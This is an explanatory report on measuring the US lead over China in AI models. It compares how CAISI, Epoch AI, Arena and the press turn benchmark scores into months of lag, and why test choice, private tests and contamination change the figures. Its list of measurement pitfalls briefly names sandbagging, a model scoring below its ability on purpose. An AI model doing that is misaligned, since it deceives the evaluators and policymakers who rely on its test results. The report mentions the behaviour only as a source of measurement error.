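# Measuring a country's lead in AI when the tests are unreliable

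## What a national lead in AI is, and who wants to know it

A national lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is the length of time by which one country's best AI models are ahead of another's. Almost every published estimate compares the United States with China, and governments, AI companies and analysts base policy on the result. The estimates differ. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's yearly AI Index, reports that the top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7 percent in March 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has figures of four months and seven months, and 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and publishes on AI risk, uses six and a half. In May CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government, put China's DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months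 behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date.

The figures disagree partly because they measure different things. The 2.7 percent is a difference in points on one leaderboard. Epoch AI's four months is the gap between models that anyone can download and models that only their developers control, whichever country they come from. The seven months is an average since 2023, over which the gap ranged from four to 14 months. CAISI's eight months is for one Chinese model on one set of tests.

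The estimates have also changed a great deal over time. Chow's *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026) recounts that some experts in late 2022 thought the US was ahead by three years or more. The estimated gap shrank to months, most visibly when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, and then seemingly to weeks in July 2026, when Moonshot AI and Alibaba released new models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the newest models from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* declared the "commanding lead" gone. A week later, British and American government testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most cyber-capable American models reached step 28.5, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary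 Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). By September, Kimi K3 had fallen from third to ninth in one widely used ranking, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*.

### Capability, scores and time

Capability is the best a model can do under good conditions. Nobody can observe it directly, so testers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In PortBench, for example, which CAISI built and keeps private, a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. Its score is the share of hidden checks that the new version passes.

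A model's score is evidence of its capability, but the score can change even when the capability doesn't. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 5 to 10 percent lower on mathematics problems without a prompt from Z.ai that asks for answers in a certain format.

A score gap is the difference in points between two models on one date. A lead, or a lag, is a length of time. To convert points into time, an analyst has to know how fast scores rise. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this feature have improved by only 6 points a year. A gap of 7 points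 therefore equals six months at the faster rate and 14 months at the slower one. Stanford's 2.7 percent figure cannot be compared with a lead in months without a similar rate for the leaderboard it comes from.

A lag in time can also be measured in two ways, as the blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). The backward lag is the time since the frontier had the laggard's current performance, and the forward lag is the time the laggard will take to reach today's frontier. Published figures usually give the backward lag, because the forward lag has to be forecast. The two can differ by a factor of two. For Kimi K3, scaling01 calculated a backward lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, but the trend for Chinese models as a whole suggested they would not match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview until 11 months after its launch in April 2026.

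People making policy arguments tend to use the backward figure when they need the forward one. 80,000 Hours, for example, cites a backward lag of six and a half months and advises people to expect whatever worries them about the strongest American AI to come from China about six months later. That holds if Chinese developers cover the next stretch as fast as American developers did. On scaling01's trend lines, they would take longer.

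### A country as its best model

In these comparisons, the national frontier is the best model from any developer in the country. CAISI plots the most capable publicly released American and Chinese models against each other, and Epoch AI uses the same definition when it states that every frontier model since 2023 was American. A single company's release can therefore change a country's measured position overnight, as Kimi K3 did on some leaderboards.

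The convention hides how many of a country's companies are ahead. The Next Web (2026) reports that in March 2026 Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI each had a model above 1,480 points on Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by human votes, while the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, stood at 1,464. The US would still have led if any three of the four American companies had released nothing. On another popular index, however, scaling01 finds that Google already trails the best Chinese models.

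A model's nationality is also less clear-cut than the charts suggest, because it depends on where the developer is based. One of Epoch AI's tables lists Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored above OpenAI's GPT-5.2, under both the United States and the United Kingdom. Much of the hardware behind Chinese models is American. 80,000 Hours describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, to train what would count as a Chinese model on about 300 rented servers of NVIDIA chips and then carry it home.

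### Released models, unreleased models and use

Most published estimates concern models that their developers have released. These are either open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers set during training) anyone can download, or closed models, which users reach only through the developer's service. People often use the gap between open and closed models as a rough substitute for the gap between the countries, because most leading Chinese companies publish the parameters of their best models and the leading American ones do not. But OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, and Alibaba has kept Qwen3-Max closed. The distinction also matters for safety, because people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards.

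A lead in unreleased models is harder to see. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the April launch, though scaling01 cautions that it may not have been the version that launched. He suspects that American developers are holding back their strongest systems because the law on frontier releases is uncertain. If so, figures for released models understate the American lead. Outsiders find it equally hard to know how much Chinese laboratories hold back.

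The third kind of lead is in the use of AI, across an economy or in armed forces, and the ranking depends heavily on what one counts. China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate and files 69.7 percent of the world's AI patents, according to The Next Web's summary of the AI Index. Fortune (2026) also puts China ahead in patents, publications and robots. These are loose indicators, since a factory robot need not run anything like a frontier model. The US leads in chatbot use. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, by 80,000 Hours' figures, while ChatGPT has more than twice that every week. Computing power also matters, because it limits how many copies of a model a country can run at once, and the US has roughly 16 times as much as China.

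The public estimates barely cover military use. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model would become military domination, and why the discussion leaves out manufacturing, energy and logistics. The benchmark figures don't answer his questions because they measure none of these things.

### Who measures

Seven organisations supply most of the evidence.

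- CAISI sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. Its tasks include assessing American and adversary AI systems and "the state of international AI competition", according to NIST.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government's counterpart and ran the Kimi K3 test jointly with CAISI.
- Epoch AI gathers results from many benchmarks and combines them in the ECI.
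- METR, an American research non-profit, measures time horizons: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, often 50 percent.
- Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index in which agent tasks and short coding problems carry 58 percent of the weight, by scaling01's count. He treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness, and it is the ranking in which Kimi K3 came third and later ninth.
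- Arena asks people to choose between the answers of different models and turns their votes into Elo points, a rating system borrowed from chess.
- Stanford's AI Index mostly collects other people's measurements once a year. Its 2.7 percent comes from Arena scores.

### What people do with the number

David Sacks, an investor and former White House "AI czar", uses the lead to argue against regulation. In June 2026 he said that the US was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts" and an AI approval agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration could lose the US the race (Fox Business, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). A year earlier he had reached the same conclusion with an estimate of three to six months. The White House explained at the time that he meant only models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind (TrendForce,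 *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*, citing Reuters). He repeated his argument against regulation after Kimi K3's release (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026). The argument also depends on how many months a given rule would delay American developers, which no estimate of the lead includes.

Others treat the lead as time that the US could partly use for safety work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that he acknowledges the American lead limits how far democratic countries can pace themselves, and that he opposes any slowdown that lets China overtake. He also wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability could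 greatly reduce the risk (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). A lead of seven or eight months is shorter than that, so either the lead has to grow or China has to slow down as well. Amodei proposes tighter controls on chips to help with the first and, eventually, coordination with authoritarian governments to help with the second.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project reads Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) as implying that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk that far would take many years, that the American lead is "nowhere near that long", and that an international agreement is therefore probably necessary. A measurement error of a few months would not change his conclusion, but it could matter a lot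 to Amodei, who hopes to accomplish a good deal within the lead.

Anthropic has also made a lead part of its own rules. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it develops risky models, and dropped a pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This lead is a company's rather than a country's, and the competitor may well be American, but Anthropic would need much the same kind of evidence to estimate it.

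Export controls are the policy aimed most directly at the size of the lead. Chhabra (2025), testifying in the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap, and Anthropic attributes much of the democracies' position to their lead in computing power. Jensen Huang, whose company NVIDIA sells the chips, was among those who said after DeepSeek's R1 that the controls had failed. Both companies have money at stake. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that China should be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone, and attributes the shorter observed lag to distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a more capable one. If so, the controls could be working even though the lag is short. To judge them, one would have to know what the lag would have been without them.

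Officials in Washington also face questions that they cannot settle with a single figure for the lead. Chow lists three: how tightly to control access to American frontier models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get other countries to adopt American AI. Adoption may depend more on price than on how many months ahead American models are. Kimi K3 cost 40 percent less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and ranked above it in Arena's text comparison.

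### How the number can go wrong

1. Analysts convert scores into months by different methods, and the same scores can yield different lags.
2. The choice of tests can favour one side. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported and about eight on CAISI's.
3. Prompts, tools and computing budgets change what a model scores.
4. Models outgrow tests. Once the best ones score near the maximum, or have met the tasks in training, a benchmark no longer shows how far apart they are.
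5. A model may score below its ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.
6. Developers may hold stronger models that no outsider can test.

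## How test scores are turned into months

To express a lead in months, an analyst has to place the models on a common scale of capability and then convert the distance between two models into time. CAISI and Epoch AI publish enough of their methods for outsiders to follow both steps. Much of the difference between their figures comes from the conversion.

### One scale for many tests

CAISI uses an approach based on item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from educational testing. When students have sat an exam, examiners can use IRT to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is, both from the same right and wrong answers. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Each model has a capability θ (theta), each task has a difficulty δ (delta), and the probability that the model solves the task is

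p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. The statistician starts with a table of which models solved which tasks and looks for the values of θ and δ that fit it best. A task that only the strongest models solve comes out as difficult, and a model that solves such tasks comes out as capable.

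This is the simplest IRT model, the one-parameter model, in which tasks differ only in difficulty. CAISI chose it because it is simple and predicts results well. It gives each AI system a single capability score, so a system that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a score somewhere in between.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If one model's θ is higher than another's, its odds are better by the same factor on every task. CAISI sets the units so that a 400-point lead means 10 times the odds of solving a task, and a 200-point lead means about three times the odds. The predictions depend only on the difference between a model's capability and a task's difficulty, so the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged.

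The weighting of the tests also affects the result. CAISI weights each domain equally, and each benchmark equally within its domain. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains. Three were mathematics tests, so each would carry a fifteenth of the total, while the single cyber test and the single abstract reasoning test would each carry a fifth. V4 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in mathematics and was far behind it on the other two tests. If all nine benchmarks had equal weight, mathematics would make up a third of the total and the gap would probably be smaller. There is a separate dispute about which tests to include.

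IRT can score a model that hasn't taken every test, because the difficulty of the tasks is known from other models' results, but the score is less certain. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, they had to base its overall cyber score on one benchmark of 41 tasks, and its confidence interval was wider than those of the other models.

### From 460 points to eight months

In its May 2026 evaluation, CAISI put GPT-5.5 at 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4's odds of solving a given task (10 to the power of 460/400). GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 solves half the time, and about 60 percent of those that V4 solves one time in ten.

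These predictions are for single tasks. Scores on a whole benchmark tend to be closer together, partly because a benchmark usually includes some tasks that both models solve and some that neither does. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent and V4 scored 46 percent, so their odds of success differed by a factor of only about four.

To convert points to months, CAISI looked for an American model that performed like V4 and found GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. If V4 and GPT-5 are equal, the American frontier gained 460 points in those eight months, or about 57 points a month. (Exact release dates give eight and a half months and 54 points a month.) CAISI gives a margin of error of 28 points either way for both scores. If the two errors are independent, the gap is uncertain by about 40 points, or about three weeks of progress at that rate.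 Sampling error therefore matters little compared with the choice of method.

The speed is less certain than the scores, because the frontier advances unevenly. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from early February 2026, scored 999 on the same scale. If it was close to the frontier at the time, American models gained about 200 points in the six months after GPT-5, or 33 a month, and another 261 in the two and a half months before GPT-5.5, or about 100 a month. A 460-point gap equals 14 months at the slower speed and four and a half at the faster one.

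CAISI smooths out the jumps with straight trend lines. Its July report defines a country's frontier models as those more capable than any earlier model from that country. It then fits a line through the ones released since OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model with reasoning. CAISI had already concluded from its May chart that the American frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by roughly eight months, which agrees with the figure for V4.

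The Decoder, a technology news site, read the May chart as showing a widening gap, and contrasted it with an independent index on which the gap was roughly constant. But a gap can widen in points without widening in time. If progress speeds up from 33 points a month to 57, an eight-month gap grows from 264 points to 456.

### Three definitions of a lag

The word "lag" covers at least three quantities:

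- The age of the matched model is the time since the leader released the model that the follower now equals. CAISI's eight months for V4 is a lag of this kind.
- The gap divided by the frontier's speed is the time the leader would need to cover the distance between the two models at its usual pace.
- The catch-up time is scaling01's forward lag, the time until the follower equals the leader's best model of today. Nobody knows it until then.

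The age of the matched model and the gap divided by speed both estimate the backward lag. All three quantities agree if the two frontiers rise along parallel straight lines, but they differ when one country progresses faster. At 57 points a month, V4's gap of 460 points is eight months of American progress. If Chinese models gained only 40 points a month, they would need eleven and a half months to reach GPT-5.5's level, and the American frontier would have risen further by then.

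Past catch-up times can be worked out from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI sets the index's scale by fixing the scores of two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. The table uses scores Epoch AI published with its 2026 comparison of open and closed models, except for the GPT-4 row, which comes from its US-China comparison.

| American model | Release | First Chinese model with a higher score | Catch-up time |
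|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | May 2024 | 14 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6 Max, April 2026 | 8 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | none by late May 2026 | more than 6 months |

The figure for Gemini 3 Pro is only a lower bound. So was the figure for o3 when Epoch AI noted, using data up to December 2025, that no Chinese model had yet passed it. The wait had lasted eight months by then, and it ended after nine. An average of only completed catch-ups leaves out the levels that Chinese developers are still working towards, so it will tend to underestimate the lag.

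### Eight points on Epoch AI's index

Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average 8 ECI points behind the best closed one, which Epoch AI reports as a lag of four months. The frontier has gained 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, and at that rate 8 points should take more than six months. Epoch AI also compares the gap to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI over eight months.

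Epoch AI's published figure of four months is an average of daily lags. For each day in the period, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The lag for that day is the time since that date.

Epoch AI uses the bootstrap to decide what counts as significantly better. It draws many random samples from its benchmark scores, with repeats, and recalculates the index for each one. If the open model scores higher than a given closed model in at least 5 percent of the samples, Epoch AI treats it as having plausibly caught up, even if it scores lower in the rest. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

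| Method | Months for a gap of about 8 points |
|---|---|
| Time since the closed leader was last not significantly better | 4 |
| The same, but the open model must have the higher score | 6 |
| Gap divided by 15 points a year | 6.4 |
| Gap divided by 14 points a year | 6.9 |
| Time from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | 8.5 |

Under the significance rule, a noisier index shortens the reported lag because it makes it harder to establish that a closed model is better. Four months is best read as the time for which the evidence clearly puts closed models ahead, and six months as the better guess at how far behind the open models are. The gap in points is also uncertain, with a 90 percent interval from 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, that interval alone gives a lag of six to more than nine months.

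CAISI and Epoch AI also measure the lag from different dates. CAISI measured V4's lag from the release of the model that V4 matched. Epoch AI counts from the last day on which the leader was still at the follower's level, which can be months later if the leader's model stayed at or near the top for a while. For example, Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 and had overtaken GPT-5, which was then more than eight months old. But the American frontier did not pass 151.6 until Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. China was therefore over eight months behind if the lag is counted from GPT-5's release, but five months behind if it is counted from Gemini 3 Pro's.

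A lag of this kind also grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, and then drops suddenly. On 19 April the best Chinese model in Epoch AI's table was GLM-5.1, with 149.94 points to GPT-5's 150. Because it fell just short of GPT-5, China's lag under the strict rule was over eight months. The next day, with Kimi K2.6, the lag was five months. Chinese developers had not made three months of progress in one day, so an average over many days is a better guide than the figure for any one of them.

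### The US-China series and a misread figure

Epoch AI uses a slightly different rule for its series comparing the two countries, which gives an average lag of seven months and a range of four to 14. It counts two models as equal if their scores are within one point of each other, and measures the lag as the time since the best American model was last equal to or worse than the best Chinese one. It leaves out the first record-holder from each country, Meta's LLaMA-65B and Baichuan's 7B model, because probably neither was at the true frontier. The 14-month maximum is the time Chinese developers took to pass GPT-4, which Epoch AI notes was the top model for about a year, far longer than any model since.

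The average of seven months therefore includes a period when China was much further behind, and the data stop in December 2025. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of only three months. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so one would expect the two averages to be closer. The rules for ties may explain some of the difference, but American open-weight models probably explain more, because they count as open but not as Chinese. In July 2023, for example, Meta's open-weight Llama 2-70B scored 113 points, while Baichuan's 7B model scored 90.

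News coverage has changed the meaning of a more recent Epoch AI figure. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI report for "a six-to-seven-month gap in intelligence" between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The figure matches one in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which places GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, a separate index for cybersecurity. That analysis compares open models with closed ones in a single field, so its figure does not update the US-China series or measure general intelligence.

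A model's lag in cybersecurity can differ considerably from its lag in general capability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.2 of December 2025 overall and Opus 4.6 of February 2026 on cyber tasks. That puts it six months behind in general capability and about four in cybersecurity. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that UK AISI, testing independently, got nearly the same cybersecurity result. On 70 narrow cyber tests, UK AISI found GLM-5.2 closest to Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months earlier. It placed DeepSeek V4 Pro between GPT-5 of August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 of November 2025. Overall, it put recent open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The gap was somewhat longer on extended attacks against simulated networks.

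Tom's Hardware also warns that the lag could grow to nine months if chip controls tighten and defences against distillation improve. The article gives no calculation for this projection.

### Why percentages mislead

According to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, the two Arena scores behind Stanford's 2.7 percent are 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview. The 39-point difference is 2.7 percent of 1,464.

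Dividing the gap by 1,464 makes no sense, because Arena's scale has no true zero either. Arena could subtract 1,000 points from every model and still predict the same votes, but the scores would be 503 and 464 and the gap would be 8.4 percent. Adding 1,000 points instead would shrink the gap to 1.6 percent. The difference of 39 points does have a meaning. On an Elo scale, 400 points correspond to a factor of 10 in the odds that users prefer one model's answer to the other's. Leaving ties aside, a 39-point lead means that people choose the American model in about 56 percent of comparisons.

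Even such a narrow margin in votes can amount to a lead of several months. According to an AI-generated digest on the page of Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), DeepSeek's R1 had 1,400 points in February 2025 and was 0.4 percent behind OpenAI's o1, so o1 had about 1,406. By March 2026, 13 months later, the top American score had risen by some 97 points, or about seven and a half a month. At that rate, the 39-point gap, or 2.7 percent, is worth about five months. This is a rough estimate from two dates, and Arena's ratings may have shifted between them, but it is in the same range as the lags from other methods.

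The margin also depends on what people are voting on. For Arena's coding comparison, *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports 1,567 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,449 for Z.ai's GLM-5, then the best open-weight model. The 118-point gap means voters prefer the American model about two times in three.

Tests scored from 0 to 100 do have a zero, but percentage gaps on them are hard to interpret for another reason. Suppose that one model has 1.5 times another's odds on every task, and that all the tasks are equally hard. When the better model solves 40 percent of them, the other solves 31 percent, which is 23 percent fewer. Once both have improved and the better one solves 90 percent, the other solves 86 percent, less than 5 percent fewer. The relative capability of the two models is the same throughout, yet the reported gap has shrunk by four fifths. (Near the top of a test, small differences in score also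 become less reliable.)

That possibility matters for the percentages from Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm, which the press has reported throughout 2026. In July, The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported that the shortfall of Chinese models had averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous 12 months, then fallen to 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent, after DeepSeek released its V4.1 Flash model in September. The article gave the earlier gap as 15 percent, the top of The Next Web's range, which makes the fall look steeper.

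Neither article explains which scores Bloomberg Intelligence compares or how it calculates the percentage. The Next Web mentions that Chinese models took two places in the ranking of LiveBench, a benchmark for language models, but doesn't say that the percentage comes from it. Without these details, nobody can convert the series into months or tell how much of its fall is due to Chinese models catching up. China Daily also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who puts China two to three months behind, but this is his own judgment, not a conversion of the 3 percent.

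Such percentages can vary widely between tests, even for the same two models. Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 13 points on long programming tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 26, a shortfall of 50 percent. On tasks in a computer terminal, they scored 81 and 85, a shortfall of 5 percent. An average across both kinds of test would depend mostly on how many of each it included.

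Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent for June 2026. For the same month, Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* used scores from Artificial Analysis and called Anthropic's Fable 5 "about 17% cleverer" than GLM-5.2. The same article notes that a comparable Western model had appeared about four months before GLM-5.2. The percentage also depends on which model's score is the denominator. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Tom's Hardware listed it at 65 points on Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. One could report that 18-point difference as an American lead of 38 percent or a Chinese shortfall of 28 percent.

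## Why testers disagree about the same models: the choice of tests

Two testers who convert scores into months the same way can still report different lags for one model, because they give it different tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by eight months on CAISI's tests but by two on DeepSeek's own, where it scored roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

### Where DeepSeek V4 Pro falls behind

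Most of the gap that CAISI measured comes from three of its nine tests. The scores below are percentages.

| Benchmark | Content | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | V4's gap to GPT-5.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | school competition mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 | 0 | public |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | school competition mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 | 3 | public |
| SMT 2025 | school competition mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 | 3 | public |
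| FrontierScience | expert-level science problems | 79 | 72 | 74 | 5 | public |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 96 | 91 | 90 | 6 | public |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing faults in real software | 81 | 79 | 74 | 7 | public |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 | 33 | private |
| PortBench | rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 | 34 | private |
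| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 | 39 | public |

On the first six of the nine tests, V4 trails GPT-5.5 by an average of 4 points and is slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, so CAISI's own data support DeepSeek's claim on those tests. On the last three, V4 trails GPT-5.5 by an average of 35 points and Opus 4.6 by 16.

The mathematics scores are so close to 100 that those tests could hardly have shown a gap. But this limit doesn't explain the whole pattern, because GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent on both FrontierScience and ARC-AGI-2, yet V4 was 5 points behind on one and 33 on the other.

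The widest gap is also the least certain, because CAISI ran V4 on only some of the hacking challenges and used item response theory to estimate its score on the full set.

CAISI's finding that V4 matches GPT-5 also depends on the choice of tests. CAISI published scores for GPT-5 in December 2025, when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from Moonshot AI. V4's evaluation shared four tests with that one, and V4 did better than GPT-5 on all four. It scored 74 percent against GPT-5's 63 on SWE-Bench Verified, 90 against 87 on GPQA, and 97 and 96 on two mathematics tests where GPT-5 scored 92. GPT-5 must have done better on other tests for the two models to be equal overall, unless CAISI's settings changed between the evaluations. Someone who cared only about mathematics, science questions and bug fixing would rank V4 ahead of GPT-5.

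### Tests that developers choose

A developer usually decides which results to publish after it has seen them. Suppose a developer runs 20 benchmarks, and its model's results are spread evenly from 16 points behind the leading model to 4 points ahead. On average, its model is 6 points behind. If the developer publishes only its ten best results, the average gap shrinks to about 1 point, even though every published score is genuine.

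Developers can also leave whole fields out of the results they publish. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with results for 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, 12 tested vision, 12 tested work as an agent, eight tested coding and three tested knowledge and reasoning. None covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or very long documents, and he found no serious mathematics. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12, so Moonshot did publish many unfavourable results. Scaling01 concludes that the results show parity in coding but cannot show that Kimi K3 is better overall than Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

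When a developer leaves a field out of its published results, its model isn't always weak in that field. Z.ai published no cybersecurity results for GLM-5.2, but CAISI later found that the model's lag was shorter in cybersecurity than overall.

Even without choosing among results, developers can raise their scores by training for the kinds of task in popular benchmarks. Scaling01 suggests this may be one reason Chinese models have risen so quickly on the Artificial Analysis index, whose tests are well known and easy to train for. Skills gained this way are real but may not carry over to other work.

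CAISI also presents its results selectively in one place. A chart in its V4 report shows the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported beside tests from CAISI's suite "on which DeepSeek V4 lags behind U.S. models". On its own, the chart exaggerates the gap, but the eight-month estimate uses the full suite, including the tests on which V4 did well.

### Contamination and private tests

Contamination is the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data. Developers train models on vast amounts of internet text, which may well include public benchmarks. A model trained on an answer can reproduce it instead of solving the task. Testers try to prevent this with held-out tests, whose tasks they keep private.

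Only two of CAISI's nine tests were private: PortBench, which CAISI built itself, and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, which comes from the ARC Prize Foundation. A limited number of outsiders may have seen the semi-private tasks. Press accounts have blurred the distinction between private and public tests. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, for example, reported that V4 did worse "in private testing", as if all nine tests were private. V4's widest gap was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI also developed but describes as public in its July report.

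V4 was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public software test, SWE-Bench Verified, and 16 points behind on the private one, PortBench. A simpler explanation than contamination is that weaker models can often fix a fault in an existing program but struggle to rewrite a whole program in another language. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 73 percent on the public test and 41 percent on the private one, almost the same as V4's 74 and 44. If contamination had raised V4's public score, it would have had to raise GPT-5.4 mini's by about as much.

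There is more direct evidence of contamination in a later Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which the security company Irregular tested for hacking ability. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that code the model recalled from memory contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined. Closed models did the same, so contamination may have inflated both sides' scores, and its effect on the gap between them is unclear. Hacking tests that use real vulnerabilities are especially prone to this problem because security researchers often publish code that exploits those vulnerabilities.

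Private tasks can also leak when a tester uses them. CAISI ran the Chinese models on servers it controlled, but it used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. In principle, this gave American companies more opportunity than Chinese ones to see the PortBench tasks, though there is no evidence that anyone trained on them.

American models do not always score highest on new tests. In November 2026, the Israeli company A Security built web applications with planted vulnerabilities especially for a comparison, so no model could have trained on them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the vulnerabilities in every run. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86 percent per run, and the other four American models found fewer.

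This result is weaker evidence of a Chinese lead than it sounds. Each application had 14 vulnerabilities, so scores of 93 and 86 percent differ by one vulnerability. The comparison included no Anthropic model, and every model worked inside A Security's own four-agent system, which may have suited some better than others. Still, the comparison shows that a test free of contamination can favour Chinese models.

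### The case against CAISI's figure

Critics can object that nobody outside CAISI can rerun PortBench. Keeping the tasks private protects them from contamination, but others then have to take CAISI's scores on trust. ARC-AGI-2 is less of a problem, because the ARC Prize Foundation has the tasks and can test the same models.

We can use the published scores to estimate how much depends on the private tests. The estimate in the table is rough because it uses simple averages, whereas CAISI fits a statistical model.

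| Tests and weights | V4's gap to GPT-5.5, in points | V4's gap to Opus 4.6, in points |
|---|---|---|
| All nine tests, equal weight for each domain (CAISI's rule) | 20 | 8 |
| The same, without PortBench | 17 | 7 |
| The same, without PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 | 13 | 4 |
| All nine tests, equal weight for each test | 14 | 5 |
| Mathematics, science and SWE-Bench Verified, equal weight for each test | 4 | V4 ahead by 1 |

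Removing PortBench shrinks V4's gap to GPT-5.5 by only 3 points. V4 would still be well behind if CAISI had used only public tests, mainly because of the hacking challenges. Weighting every test equally has about twice the effect of removing PortBench, and anyone can check that choice.

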